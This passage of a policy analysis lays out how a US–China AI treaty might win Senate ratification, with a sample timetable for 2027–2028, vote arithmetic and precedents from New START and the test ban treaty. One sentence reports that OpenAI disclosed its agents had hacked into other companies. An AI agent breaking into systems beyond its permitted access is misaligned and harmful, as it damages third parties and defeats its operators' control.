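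Voting in the session after an election helped New START. Democrats had 58 seats in December 2010 and would have 53 in January, so waiting would have raised the number of Republicans needed from nine to 14. Three of the 13 Republicans who voted yes were about to leave the Senate. The same timing would not help this December, because a treaty would need 20 Republicans with only 47 Democrats in the outgoing Senate, and there is no treaty to vote on.

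An incident is harder to plan for. Solender observes that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines after crises, and cites the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But although OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked into other companies led to letters and bills, the Cruz–Klobuchar talks had still stalled by late September. Much would depend on who caused the next incident. If a Chinese company did, senators might refuse to deal with Beijing, much as they turned away from SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. If an American company did, they might want to regulate American companies first. A president can prepare by having a finished treaty text ready before an incident happens.

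Waiting for the next president makes sense only if Trump won't negotiate. A Democrat elected in 2028 would keep more Democratic votes than Trump would. But unless Democrats gained more seats, the new president would have to find at least 11 Republican votes without a Republican president's help.

### A sample timetable

The timetable below assumes that Trump or events made an agreement possible early in 2027. The dates and vote thresholds are illustrative. The eight months from signature to vote is about how long New START took.

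| Stage | When | What happens | Postpone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings before the talks | January–February 2027 | Officials ask party leaders, committee chairs and about 20 Republicans for their terms | Trump won't say publicly that he wants an agreement |
| Negotiation | March–July 2027 | Senators from both parties follow the talks, and the two governments test inspections | The tests miss violations that the Joint Chiefs consider dangerous |
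| Private head count | August 2027 | Staff from both parties show senators the main terms | Fewer than 15 Republicans are open to them |
| Signature and submission | September 2027 | The Senate receives the treaty, its annexes and a draft implementing law | The annexes or the verifiability report are unfinished |
| Hearings | October 2027–February 2028 | Three committees question officials, inspectors and critics | 34 senators have publicly promised to vote no |
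| Conditions | March–April 2028 | Foreign Relations writes the resolution | A condition needed to reach 67 votes is one that China has refused |
| Floor vote | May 2028 | The Senate debates and votes | Fewer than 67 senators have firmly promised to vote yes and attend |

Schumer should be among the first people the officials brief. The majority can control which measures reach the floor (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026), and Democrats re-elected him as their leader on 1 December. He defeated Senator Van Hollen, who had led the letter asking for an agreement.

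In *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), the Arms Control Association expects Chris Coons of Delaware to chair Foreign Relations and Jack Reed of Rhode Island to chair Armed Services. The Rio Times had found no announcement of the Foreign Relations chairmanship by 30 November. A chairman who supports the treaty could schedule hearings, which Jesse Helms refused to do for the test ban treaty. Angus King of Maine, who will probably lead the subcommittee on nuclear forces, has steadily supported new nuclear weapons, so his view of the treaty's military terms might influence Republicans.

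The last condition in the table is strict because head counts can make a treaty look safer than it is. Suppose 64 senators are firmly in favour and six more each have a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. If the six decide independently, the chance of getting the three more votes needed to reach 67 is about 82 per cent. But if all six are waiting for the same colleague to decide, as many Republicans seemed to wait for Dole and Lott in 1997, they will vote together. The treaty will then get either 70 votes or 64, and its chance of passing is only 60 per cent.

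Schumer should also avoid a binding agreement on the date until 67 senators have promised their votes, because in 1999 cancelling such an agreement required the consent of every senator. He and the Republican leader could agree early on the length of the debate and leave the date open.

If the vote slips past the summer of 2028, supporters should probably wait until after the election on 7 November. They would have less than two months before the new Congress arrives on 3 January 2029, and Trump leaves office on 20 January. Obama took six weeks to ratify New START after the Senate approved it. At that pace, a treaty approved just before Christmas 2028 would need the next president's signature. For Trump to sign it before he leaves, officials would have to prepare the certifications and other paperwork before the vote.
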